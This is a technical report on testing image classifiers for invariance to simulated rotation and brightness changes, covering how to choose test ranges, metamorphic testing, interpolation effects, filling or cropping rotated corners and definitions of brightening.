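# Testing image classifiers for invariance with simulated rotation and brightness changes

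## What an invariance test measures

An invariance test checks whether an image classifier's prediction stays the same when one aspect of an image changes but the correct label does not. The tester rotates an image by 1, 2 and 3 degrees, or brightens it by 2, 4 and 6 percent, and compares the classifier's prediction for each copy with its prediction for the original. The test matters because cameras in everyday use are seldom level, and the lighting seldom matches that of the training images.

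An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed list. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It computes a score for every class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and that score is the model's confidence. Developers adjust the model's internal weights on a training set, a large collection of images with their correct labels, rather than writing the rules for computing scores themselves. They then measure accuracy, the share of correct predictions, on a test set of labelled images kept out of training.

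This procedure does not guarantee stable answers. Turning a photograph by three degrees changes a large share of the numbers in the grid, although a person would still give the picture the same label. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) compared several versions of a convolutional network, a common design that slides small filters across the image. All of them lost accuracy steadily as the rotation increased from 0 to 20 degrees. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also describes many vision models as unreliable when images are rotated, rescaled or sheared.

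### The definition and its substitute

*ML4ML* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2021) defines invariance using subsets of all the images a model could receive. The images in each subset are "largely similar" but vary in one aspect, such as orientation. A model M is invariant to that aspect if M(x) = M(y) for any two images x and y from the same subset, where M(x) is the prediction for x. For example, one subset might hold all possible photographs of a particular parked car that differ only in camera tilt. If the model's predictions differ for any two of these photographs, it is not invariant to rotation.

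Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, calls this a strict requirement for any model, and in practice the interesting quantity is how far a model falls short of it. Liao and colleagues write the degree of inconsistency as a function of the model and all the subsets, and they give three reasons why obtaining it is almost impossible:

- Nobody can identify all the subsets, or collect every image that belongs to one of them.
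- "Largely similar" is imprecise and subjective. One tester might admit a photograph in which the car's shadow has moved, and another might exclude it.
- There is no true function for the degree of inconsistency. Nothing settles whether a model that changes its answer on a tenth of images at every angle is better or worse than one that stays steady up to 20 degrees and then fails badly.

Testers therefore create the subsets by computer. They take an ordinary test set and apply a transformation family to each image. A transformation family is a set of changes of one kind, ordered by a number called the index variable. Each value of the index variable is a setting, and a setting of zero leaves the image unchanged. Liao and colleagues recommend evenly spaced settings on both sides of zero. Their example for rotation runs from -90 to 90 degrees in steps of 3, which makes 61 settings, and their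 example for brightness runs from -25 to 25 percent in steps of 1, which makes 51. With a test set of 10,000 images, the rotation family requires 610,000 predictions, which a computer can make unattended.

To get past the three obstacles, the tester stipulates that the test set represents all possible images, that "largely similar" means "related by one of these 61 rotations", and that a chosen formula replaces the missing function. This substitution works only for what Liao calls definable variation, meaning a change that one can describe explicitly, quantify and control in steps. Rotation and brightening qualify, but a change of background does not, at least without a good deal of extra machinery. Even in a simple family, more than the index variable may change. Rotating a square picture leaves empty corners, which the tester has to crop or fill in, and a brightness family may also involve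 adjustments to contrast or colour balance.

### Accuracy, equivariance and adversarial noise

Invariance is different from accuracy. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly invariant to rotation, but on a test set with ten equally common classes it is right one time in ten. More sensible classifiers can also have similar accuracy but different invariance, as Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *Manitest*.

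A more recent experiment shows that perfect invariance can accompany either higher or lower accuracy. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) built a network whose design guarantees the same output for an image and its rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They trained it from scratch on nine datasets and compared it with the ordinary network on which they had based it. On a dataset of aircraft types, the invariant network reached 48.60 percent accuracy, against 29.13 percent for the ordinary one. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, it reached 27.72 percent, against 35.79 percent. They also trained the ordinary network on rotated copies of its training images, a standard way to teach invariance known as augmentation, and this lowered accuracy by 7.71 points on average.

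Papers do not always distinguish consistency from robust accuracy. In this report, consistency means agreement between the predictions for the original and the changed image, whether or not they are correct. Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly at every tested setting. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses "robustness" for the share of images that a model classifies correctly under one given combination of changes. To interpret a figure for "invariance" or "robustness", readers need to know whether it depends on the correct labels.

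Equivariance requires the output to change along with the input. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) states it as f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), meaning that applying the change t to the input x has the same effect as applying some corresponding change t′ to the output. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing. One program may need both. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues) gives the example of an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it. When the object moves across the picture, the box should move by a corresponding amount, but its size and the name should stay the same. Which requirement applies depends on the change as well as the program. In *TigAug* (2025), a method for testing traffic-light detectors, adding rain to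 a street scene should leave the output unchanged, while recolouring a light from red to green should change the output to match.

Many people believe that convolutional networks are invariant to shifts by design, and *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) traces this belief to a confusion between invariance and equivariance. When an object moves, the pattern of filter responses moves with it, which is equivariance, but the final label may still change. More invariance is also not always better. Hölzl and colleagues built a second version of their network that kept track of orientation up to the final classification step, and it beat the fully invariant version by 4.97 points on average. Some tasks even depend on differences that an invariant model would ignore, such as grading vegetables by size, an example Liao mentions.

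An invariance test does not measure robustness to adversarial noise. An attacker computes a small change to each pixel, often too faint to notice, that makes the model predict a different class. On a CIFAR-10 image the attacker can change 3,072 numbers, while a rotation test varies only the angle. Fawzi and Frossard drew the comparison by measuring the smallest geometric change that fools a classifier, in place of the smallest pixel change. Good results on one test do not carry over to the other. A rotation of a few degrees can alter the pixels along a sharp edge far more than the faint noise in a typical attack, so a guarantee against such noise does not cover the rotation. A model whose predictions stay the same through 30 degrees of rotation may still be fooled by adversarial noise, which a camera would not produce by accident.

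### Testing without new labels

Checking a program normally requires knowing the right output for each input. Software testers call the source of that knowledge a test oracle, and many programs have no practical one. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the sine function to show how to test a program without one. Few people could say offhand whether sin(12) is -0.5365, but sin(x) = sin(π - x), so a tester can run the program again on π - 12 and check that the two outputs agree. A known relation between the outputs for related inputs is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, where one example is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Checking a path through a large network is hard, but if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to b must equal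 the shortest distance from b to a, so a mismatch proves that the program has a bug.

For classifiers, invariance is a metamorphic relation that requires the prediction for the rotated copy to equal the prediction for the original. Nobody has to label 610,000 rotated pictures, and a tester who only wants to measure consistency can start from unlabeled photographs. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to image search, where an edited query picture should still bring up results from the original's category. A metamorphic relation doesn't have to be equality. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image. If someone attaches an unrelated region to the image, the program should still find every lesion it found before,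 and perhaps some new ones.

The relation for the sine function can be proved mathematically, but the relation for a rotated photograph rests on a human judgement that the label still applies. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, looked for programming errors using relations that included some exact ones. For example, they reordered the pixels of all training and test images in the same way and retrained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. They could prove from the mathematics of the algorithm that its scores had to stay the same to within a millionth. Using their relations, they caught 71 percent of the bugs they had planted in two image classifiers. They also observe that nobody expects a classifier to be right every time, so a single wrong answer does not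 establish a bug. One changed prediction at 12 degrees is likewise weak evidence about a model, which is why invariance tests report rates over many images.

The test also misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model classifies a deer as a horse at every angle, its prediction never changes, so the model passes. Finding the error requires comparing the prediction with the correct label.

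### From single units to whole models

Tests of this kind for neural networks go back at least to 2009, when Goodfellow, Le and colleagues examined individual units inside a network in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They found inputs to which a unit responded strongly, transformed them by measured amounts, such as degrees of rotation, and counted how often the unit still responded. In 2015 Fawzi and Frossard introduced a method that tests the final label instead and works for any classifier. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) introduced maps of a network's sensitivity to shifts. Liao and colleagues argued that a single score hides too much, and proposed heat maps that compare every pair of settings, along with other models trained to interpret them. Arif and colleagues test one or two changes at a time and use the results to predict how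 a model will do under three or four at once. *REViT* (2026) rotates images by random angles, sometimes flipping them too, and reports that between 96 and 99.9 percent of predictions stay the same for networks designed to handle rotation. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, can both recognise the content of a transformed image and name the transformation.

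Running or judging such a test raises two questions. The first is how to run it well, which includes choosing which changes to apply and how far, making the images, and scoring and interpreting the results. The second is what we can conclude about real changes from a test that only simulates them. Goodfellow and colleagues faced the second question in the earliest work, when they ran their test on both synthetic striped patterns and natural video and compared the scores. For shifts in position, the two sets of scores agreed well across 378 small networks. They could not find as close a match for rotation. They had produced the rotation in the videos by turning a camera by hand, which added small movements of other kinds.

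## Deciding which changes to test and how far to go

Before making any images, a tester has to decide which changes should not affect the correct label, and up to what size. The settings that keep the original image's label correct form the label-preserving range. A changed prediction within this range counts against the model. A wider test range penalises good models for changed predictions that may be correct, and a narrower one misses failures that users will meet.

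### How the task and the class limit the range

A change that is irrelevant to one task can be essential to another. Unlike the vegetable grader, a surveillance system needs strong invariance to size, because it has to detect people whether they appear large or small. Liao leaves such decisions to the model's developer, who knows the application.

The range also differs between classes within one task. A plain ball has no upright position, so its label stays correct at any angle. A printed 6 keeps its label through a moderate tilt, becomes ambiguous on its side, and reads as a 9 at 180 degrees. If a tester rotates digits through 360 degrees and requires the same answer at every angle, a model that reads every image correctly will fail on 6 and 9.

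Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, collected images of this kind to test vision-language models. The collection includes 342 strings made from 6, 9, b, q, d and p, characters that each become another of the six when turned upside down. Rotation also reverses their order, so "6b" becomes "q9". The rest of the collection is 68 pictures from the web that show something different when inverted. Two annotators checked each picture, and the team dropped any without a stable second meaning. They describe such pictures as rare, which suggests that a tester can usually handle them with a short list of exceptions.

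Six of the nine small models tested read more than 93 percent of the strings correctly either way up. These models correctly changed their answers when the image was turned, so a consistency test would have marked nearly all of those answers as failures. The models were much worse at predicting from the original image what it would become when turned, with best scores of 6.14 percent on the strings and 26.47 percent on the pictures. Asking such a model which images will change meaning is therefore a poor way to screen a test set, and a person should look at the turned images instead.

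### Setting the range from operating conditions

A tester can base the limits of the range on operating conditions, human performance or convention. Operating conditions relate the result most directly to how the classifier will be used. For a fixed camera, the tester can measure how far the mount tilts and how much the light varies over a day, then test that range plus some margin. The resulting ranges can be as narrow as 2 degrees or as wide as 30, as in a study of aircraft cameras described in a later section.

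People using this approach overlook conditions, and a checklist helps with that. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, started from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,470 ways in which light, air, objects, cameras or software can disturb a computer vision system. They kept the 954 entries relevant to changes in a single image and compared them with 50 image changes available in two software collections. Of these, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously. They chose eight for their experiments, including brightness, contrast and blur.

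### Setting the range from human performance

The argument for using human performance is that a system that takes over a person's task should cope with any image the person could recognise. In an earlier paper, Hu and colleagues proposed a requirement that precisely defines a change, gives a range of values for it, and states which outputs must stay the same and which must change with the input. As an example, they added random noise to a street photograph and used a formula to estimate that people would not notice it up to a variance of 0.067. Yet at a variance of 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light.

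For the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues measured what people could recognise, in three steps:

1. They placed every altered image on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1. The scale is one minus a measure called visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original's visible information survives. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as 0. The scale is needed because the same brightening can hide an object in a bright photograph and reveal one in a dark photograph.
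2. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. For each type of change there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
3. The team grouped the images by visual change and used a statistical test to find where people did significantly worse. They set one threshold for correct answers and another for answers that matched those given for the originals.

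The experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was repeated for four of the changes on CIFAR-10, whose images have much lower resolution.

| Change | ImageNet, correct | ImageNet, consistent | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
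| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

These thresholds are approximate. Elsewhere the paper gives the ImageNet figures for brightness as 0.8 and 0.86. Image quality alone can hardly explain why the consistency threshold for contrast is so much lower on the sharper photographs. The thresholds also do not carry over from one set of images to another, and Hu and colleagues say that a tester needs new human data for each combination of task, type of image and change.

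None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. However, the requirement for correct answers allowed no loss of accuracy, so ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, missed it for brightness because its accuracy fell from 99.56 to 99.17 percent. A tester who adopts a human-based range should therefore report how much accuracy a model lost as well as whether it passed.

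Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, with 7,718 participants, 14 types of change and 16 categories to choose from. Human accuracy fell slowly as visual change increased, then faster after a turning point that depended on the type of change. This turning point is a natural place to end a test range. Across the full scale, none of the 21 models matched human accuracy, although three matched or exceeded human consistency under one common type of noise.

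Neither study tested rotation. The scale of visual change suits only changes to pixel values, and Shen and colleagues note that geometric changes need a different measure. A tester could still run the same experiment with the rotation angle as the scale, since 20 degrees is the same turn for every image. The main drawback is the cost of the experiment. Basing the range on what people can recognise can also include conditions that the system will never meet. The 200-millisecond limit, however, narrows the range, because people would recognise more with more time.

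### Setting the range by convention

Many testers reuse published settings. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, contains ImageNet photographs altered at five fixed strengths for each type of change. Reusing these strengths saves work and makes results comparable, but they aren't based on any particular camera or task.

Testing only at fixed strengths can also leave gaps in the range of changes covered. Shen and colleagues divided their scale of visual change into 40 equal parts and counted how many contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 59 percent of the scale for brightness and 33 percent for motion blur. The gaps affected comparisons between models. Two versions of a model called NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but the newer one did better over the full scale. The benchmark results didn't show this difference because ImageNet-C has hardly any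 images with weak noise.

In most cases, the tester should base the range of each change on operating conditions, then exclude any part of the range where people can no longer recognise the image. A separate run over a conventional range is worth adding when the results have to be compared with published ones.

### Models that are too invariant

A model can also ignore changes that matter, so that its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call this fault excessive invariance and examine it in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. The extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "cat".

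An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed that limited changes to an image can change which digit people see. The researchers started with an image of one digit, such as an 8, and searched the training set for a different digit that nearly matched it after a small shift, turn or rescaling. They then altered the 8 to look more like that digit, within a fixed limit. One version limited the number of altered pixels, and people gave a new label to 55 percent of the altered images. The other limited how much any single pixel could change, and people gave a new label to 21 percent.

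Models trained to resist adversarial noise agreed with the human label on less than 58 percent of the images that people relabelled in the first version, and less than 5 percent in the second. Jacobsen and colleagues found that these models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones. Training them to ignore small disturbances had also taught them to ignore strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Careless augmentation could cause the same problem with rotation, for instance if a developer rotates training images of a 6 by up to 180 degrees and keeps the label.

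A consistency test cannot detect this fault, because it counts every unchanged prediction as a success. ISO/IEC (2023), in the international standard 24029-2, has separate terms for the two properties involved: stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies. To check both, the tester can pair the consistency test with a second test made of changes that should alter the answer:

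1. Select original images that the model classifies correctly.
2. Apply a change with a known new label. Turn a 6 by 180 degrees to make a 9, or mirror a "turn left" sign to make "turn right".
3. Count how often the prediction moves to the new label. A 6 that becomes a 4 when inverted has changed, but it is still wrong.
4. Report this share next to the consistency score.

A model that answers "6" at every angle scores 100 percent for consistency on images of a 6, but zero on the second test. Both tests should leave out settings at which people disagree about the label, such as a rotation that puts a 6 on its side.

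### What standards and aviation guidance require

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its 2023 standard, on mathematical proofs, requires developers to use clearly defined attributes to describe a network's domain, meaning the inputs it should handle. It recommends setting bounds on those attributes when specifying robustness. One example is a face-capture system with a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and performance that declines when the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. Another example states that every rotation of a particular car image within 5 degrees should still be labeled "car". The 5 degrees are only an illustration, and ISO/IEC points out that proving the statement for one image guarantees nothing about other images.

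The standard also allows an open-ended test, which measures the range over which the output stays the same. The earlier technical report in the series, ISO/IEC (2021), describes a similar property called "maximum stable space". Reporting a model's measured range is useful when nobody can yet justify a required one.

Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, is closer to an ordinary invariance test and gives invariance to rotation as an example of stability. In a draft dated 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) requires the organisation to document the intended domain of use and set the pass mark before the assessment. The pass mark depends on the task and the use. The draft also recommends describing the type, variability and intensity of the expected changes, with a justification. It treats behaviour inside and outside the intended domain as different properties, so testers should report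 results from beyond the operating range separately.

According to Stefani and colleagues (2026), the guidelines of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require applicants to demonstrate the "completeness" of the operational design domain, the conditions under which an AI component is meant to work. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to define that domain. EASA is still developing its rules; *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026.

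### A worked specification

A hypothetical phone app helps people with poor sight find their way around an office building. Its classifier recognises the ten digits on doors, arrow signs in eight directions, lit and unlit lamps, balls, and everyday objects such as mugs and chairs. The developer has collected photographs from pilot users and shown altered copies to volunteers. All the figures below are invented.

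| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation range | -30 to 30 degrees | Pilot users held the phone within 28 degrees of level in 99 percent of photographs. |
| Rotation step | 2 degrees, 31 settings | Any failure that spans at least 4 degrees will show up at two or more settings. |
| Excluded from rotation | Arrow signs | The directions are 45 degrees apart, so beyond 22.5 degrees a turned arrow is closer to the next direction. |
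| Excluded from rotation | Balls | A ball looks the same at every angle, so including it would raise the average while testing only the background. |
| Brightness range | -40 to 30 percent | The lower end matches the darkest corridor. Above 30 percent, volunteers began to miss white mugs on white tables. |
| Brightness step | 5 percentage points, 15 settings | A trial with steps of 1 point gave almost the same results. |
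| Excluded from brightness | Lit and unlit lamps | Brightening an unlit lamp can make it look lit. |

The digits 6 and 9 stay in the rotation test because they remain readable at 30 degrees. They also appear in the second test, where the developer turns them by 180 degrees and expects the classifier to give the other digit. Arrow signs turned by 45 degrees should also receive the label of the next direction. Before running the tests, the developer sets the pass marks at 97 percent consistency for every setting and 95 percent correct new labels in the second test.

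If users later start holding the phone upside down, the developer will have to extend the rotation range to the full circle and exclude 6 and 9 as well. The developer could avoid this by using the phone's tilt sensor to turn each photograph upright before classifying it.

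## Making the rotated and brightened images

After fixing the ranges, the tester uses software to make an altered copy of every image at every setting. Rotating or brightening a stored image also changes things the tester did not mean to change, such as its sharpness, corners or contrast. If one of these side effects changes the classifier's output, the tester may mistake that change for sensitivity to angle or brightness.

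### Rotating a grid of pixels

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, use the standard formula for turning an image about its centre. If (u, v) is the position of a point measured from the centre, rotation by an angle θ moves the point to (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ

The four coefficients form the rotation matrix, with cos θ and −sin θ in its top row and sin θ and cos θ in its bottom row. Software usually numbers pixel rows from the top down, which reverses the direction of the turn, so the tester should check one rotated image to see which way a positive angle turns it.

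Moving each original pixel with this formula would leave holes, because the moved pixels rarely land exactly on the positions of the new grid. Software therefore works backwards, a procedure known as inverse mapping. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the point of the original that belongs there:

u = u′ cos θ + v′ sin θ

v = −u′ sin θ + v′ cos θ

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure, with a different formula for the positions, to simulate a camera that turns sideways.

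When an image is rotated by 10 degrees, the new pixel at (40, 30) comes from the point (44.60, 22.60), which lies between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the nearer ones. The weights are 0.16 for the pixel at (44, 22), 0.24 each for (45, 22) and (44, 23), and 0.36 for (45, 23). If a sharp vertical edge runs between the two columns, with values of 40 on the left and 200 on the right, the new pixel gets 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 200 = 136, a grey that was on neither side of the edge.

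Two other methods are common. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the value of the closest pixel, in this case 200. This preserves the original values but makes slanted edges jagged. Bicubic interpolation combines sixteen pixels and keeps more fine detail than bilinear interpolation.

The choice of interpolation method can change a test's result considerably. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) rotated CIFAR-10 images through a full circle in 1-degree steps and measured robust accuracy. They trained one network on images rotated with bilinear interpolation, choosing the worst of ten random angles each time. It reached 50.21 percent on test images made with the same method, but 36.95 percent on images made with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Another network turned every image to a standard orientation before classifying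 it. Its robust accuracy was 34.57 percent with nearest-neighbour interpolation and 74.49 percent with bicubic.

A test report should name the interpolation method, which testers can easily overlook because software picks one by default. For random rotations, Gandikota and colleagues used nearest-neighbour interpolation, which was the default in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library.

### Why the unrotated image is the sharpest

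At 0 degrees every new pixel coincides with an original one, so bilinear interpolation leaves the pixel values unchanged. The same is true at 90, 180 and 270 degrees if the image is square and turns about its exact centre. At every other angle, interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly. Over all possible positions between pixels, this averaging reduces fine random grain to about two-thirds of its original strength.

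Most of the blur from interpolation appears within the first degree or two of rotation. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, a 1-degree turn moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about 2 pixels. Away from the centre, the new pixels therefore fall at varying positions between the old ones, and the average blur changes little from there to 30 degrees, so the unrotated image is the only sharp one in this range. A classifier that depends on fine texture may lose accuracy from the blur between 0 and 1 degree and then hold steady, which looks like extreme sensitivity to tiny rotations.

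When a classifier responds differently to a rotated image, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the rotation and how much from interpolation. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, compared ResNet-50's internal responses to an image and to a shifted or rotated copy, after reversing the shift or rotation in the responses. In the last of the network's four blocks, the correlation was 0.88 for shifts by whole pixels, which need no interpolation, and 0.77 for rotations. They suggest that convolutional filters suit shifts better than rotations and that interpolation adds artefacts, but they consider the two effects difficult to separate completely.

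One remedy is to blur the unrotated image as well. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares bilinear interpolation with a Gaussian method, which averages over neighbouring pixels and so smooths the image even when nothing moves. In its experiments on deformed images, the choice of method affected the results only for very small displacements, which is also where a difference in sharpness between the original and the copy matters most.

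Rotating a larger photograph and then shrinking it is better still. If the original is 896 pixels wide and the classifier takes images 224 pixels wide, the interpolation during rotation mixes points only a quarter of a final pixel apart. The shrinking also smooths every copy, including the unrotated one. This method doesn't work for CIFAR-10, because no larger versions of its images exist.

### Filling the empty corners

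The empty corners that rotation leaves grow quickly at small angles and slowly after that. For a 224-pixel image, the geometry works out as follows:

| Angle | Empty share of the frame | Side of the largest upright square without fill | Zoom when enlarged to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 4 percent | 207 pixels | 1.08 |
| 15 degrees | 10 percent | 183 pixels | 1.22 |
| 30 degrees | 15 percent | 164 pixels | 1.37 |
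| 45 degrees | 17 percent | 158 pixels | 1.41 |

Rotating an image leaves its corners empty, and these are usually filled with black. This adds four dark triangles with sharp slanted edges, which a photograph from a tilted camera would not contain. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, report that these corners lower accuracy beyond the effect of the rotation itself.

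Whether the filled corners stand out depends on the images. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* fills them with white, which is invisible around letters on a white page but conspicuous in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The paper's main analysis uses only turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which leave no corners to fill but exclude the small tilts that most tests of everyday cameras focus on.

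The black triangles in the corners also reveal the angle of rotation. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been turned, and compared images with black corners to cropped images. Black corners reduced one network's average error from 1.24 to 0.86 degrees. Another network's errors were nearly the same in both cases, at 1.23 and 1.24 degrees, so not every network uses the cue.

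Engstrom and colleagues tested whether their classifiers failed because rotation pushed parts of the picture out of the frame. They added a black border to each image before rotating it, so that nothing was lost, and trained networks on the bordered images. If the lost corners had caused the failures, robust accuracy should have risen. For ordinary networks under rotations of up to 30 degrees, it fell instead, from 24.71 to 12.44 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 44.98 to 23.81 percent on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network also trained on rotated and shifted images scored almost the same either way, 76.33 and 76.32 percent.

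Missing content is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. The comparison cannot rule out an effect of the black areas themselves, because a rotated border appears to the classifier as a tilted frame. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also compares the two arrangements, on images about 30 pixels wide, and describes the results as similar.

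Mirror padding fills the corners by reflecting the picture at its border. This avoids dark triangles, although it can duplicate part of an object near the edge. Engstrom and colleagues tested both fillings on CIFAR-10, using rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Filling used in training | Tested with black corners | Tested with mirrored corners |
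|---|---|---|
| No rotated images in training | 8.08 | 5.37 |
| Black | 59.87 | 40.55 |
| Mirrored | 41.46 | 53.95 |
| Black or mirrored, at random | 56.95 | 52.60 |

Robust accuracy was 12 to 19 points lower when the corners were filled differently in testing than in training. The drop was much smaller when each image was tested with a single random rotation and shift. In that test, the network trained with black corners scored 91.09 percent with black corners and 87.67 percent with mirrored ones. The filling affects robust accuracy more because an image counts as wrong if the network misclassifies any tested version of it.

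A developer who both trains and tests with black corners will get a misleadingly high score, because real photographs have neither kind of filled corner. Training on both fillings at random lowered the score on each test by only a few points, so it is a sensible precaution.

The filling matters less when the empty area is small. Lao and colleagues tried five treatments of the border while shifting CIFAR-10 images by small whole-pixel distances as a defence against adversarial noise. Accuracy under attack ranged only from 54.29 to 55.24 percent. The choice of filling probably has little effect on a test limited to 2 degrees of tilt, which leaves less than 2 percent of the frame empty.

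### Cropping and its side effects

Cropping removes the corners instead of filling them. Take an upright square of side q, centred in a picture of side s that has turned by an angle a between 0 and 90 degrees. Seen from the turned picture, the corners of the square reach a distance of (q/2)(cos a + sin a) towards its edges. That distance must not exceed s/2, so the largest square has this side:

q = s / (cos a + sin a)

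At 15 degrees, cos a + sin a is 1.225, so a 224-pixel image keeps a square about 183 pixels wide. At 30 degrees the square is about 164 pixels wide and has 54 percent of the original area. The classifier takes 224-pixel images, so the software enlarges this crop by a factor of 1.37. Objects look larger and anything near the edge is lost, and both effects increase with the angle. A tester who uses the largest crop that fits at each angle is therefore testing rotation and zoom together.

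Using the same crop size for all angles removes this difference. For a range of -30 to 30 degrees, the tester cuts a 164-pixel square out of every copy, including the unrotated one, and enlarges them all equally. The tester does not have to enlarge anything if the original photograph is at least 306 pixels on its shorter side, because it then still contains a full 224-pixel square after a turn of 30 degrees.

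Edixhoven and colleagues instead blacked out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both training and test images. A circle has the same outline at every angle and keeps 79 percent of the area. This method suits a developer who can train the network on such images, but a finished classifier was probably not trained on them. For a finished classifier, the square crop is safer, with accuracy on the cropped images at 0 degrees reported next to accuracy on the uncropped images.

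Resizing can also matter for turns of exactly 90 degrees, which need no interpolation. Many networks shrink their internal maps by sampling every second position. If the sampled positions are not symmetric in the image, the network samples different pixels after a turn. Edixhoven and colleagues showed that to avoid this, the input size minus the filter size must be divisible by the step between samples in every layer.

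In one demonstration, a small network designed to ignore 90-degree rotations used a filter size of 3 and a step of 2. When the images were 33 pixels wide, the step divided 33 − 3 exactly, and the network could not distinguish an image from its rotated copy. When the images were 32 pixels wide, the step did not divide 32 − 3 exactly, and the network learned to tell the two apart perfectly. Anyone testing a network of this type should therefore keep the input size it was designed for.

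Traces of file compression remain after cropping. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and leaves a faint grid. Rotating the picture tilts this grid, whereas the grid in a photograph taken with a tilted camera is parallel to the frame. Woehrer found that some networks trained on large collections used the grid to estimate the rotation angle. One network's average error rose from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees when Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEG again, which added an upright grid over the tilted one.

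Networks trained on only 1,474 photographs depended on the grid far less. All of these networks were trained to predict the angle, and an ordinary classifier is less likely to learn to detect it. It is still an easy precaution to save every copy once as JPEG, at the same quality, after all other changes, and to treat the unrotated image the same way.

### Adding, multiplying and gamma

"Brighten by 25 percent" can mean several different operations on the stored pixel values, which run from 0 to 255:

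- Adding gives v′ = v + 0.25 × 255. Every value rises by about 64.
- Multiplying gives v′ = 1.25 × v. Bright values rise more than dark ones, and black stays black.
- Gamma correction gives v′ = 255 × (v/255)^γ. An exponent γ below 1 brightens the image, mostly in the middle tones, and leaves black and white where they are.

An exponent has no natural percentage, so the table uses 0.8, which brightens a middle grey of 128 by about 15 percent.

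| Original value | Adding 25 percent of full scale | Multiplying by 1.25 | Gamma with exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 104 | 50 | 58 |
| 128 | 192 | 160 | 147 |
| 200 | 255 | 250 | 210 |
| 230 | 255 | 255 | 235 |

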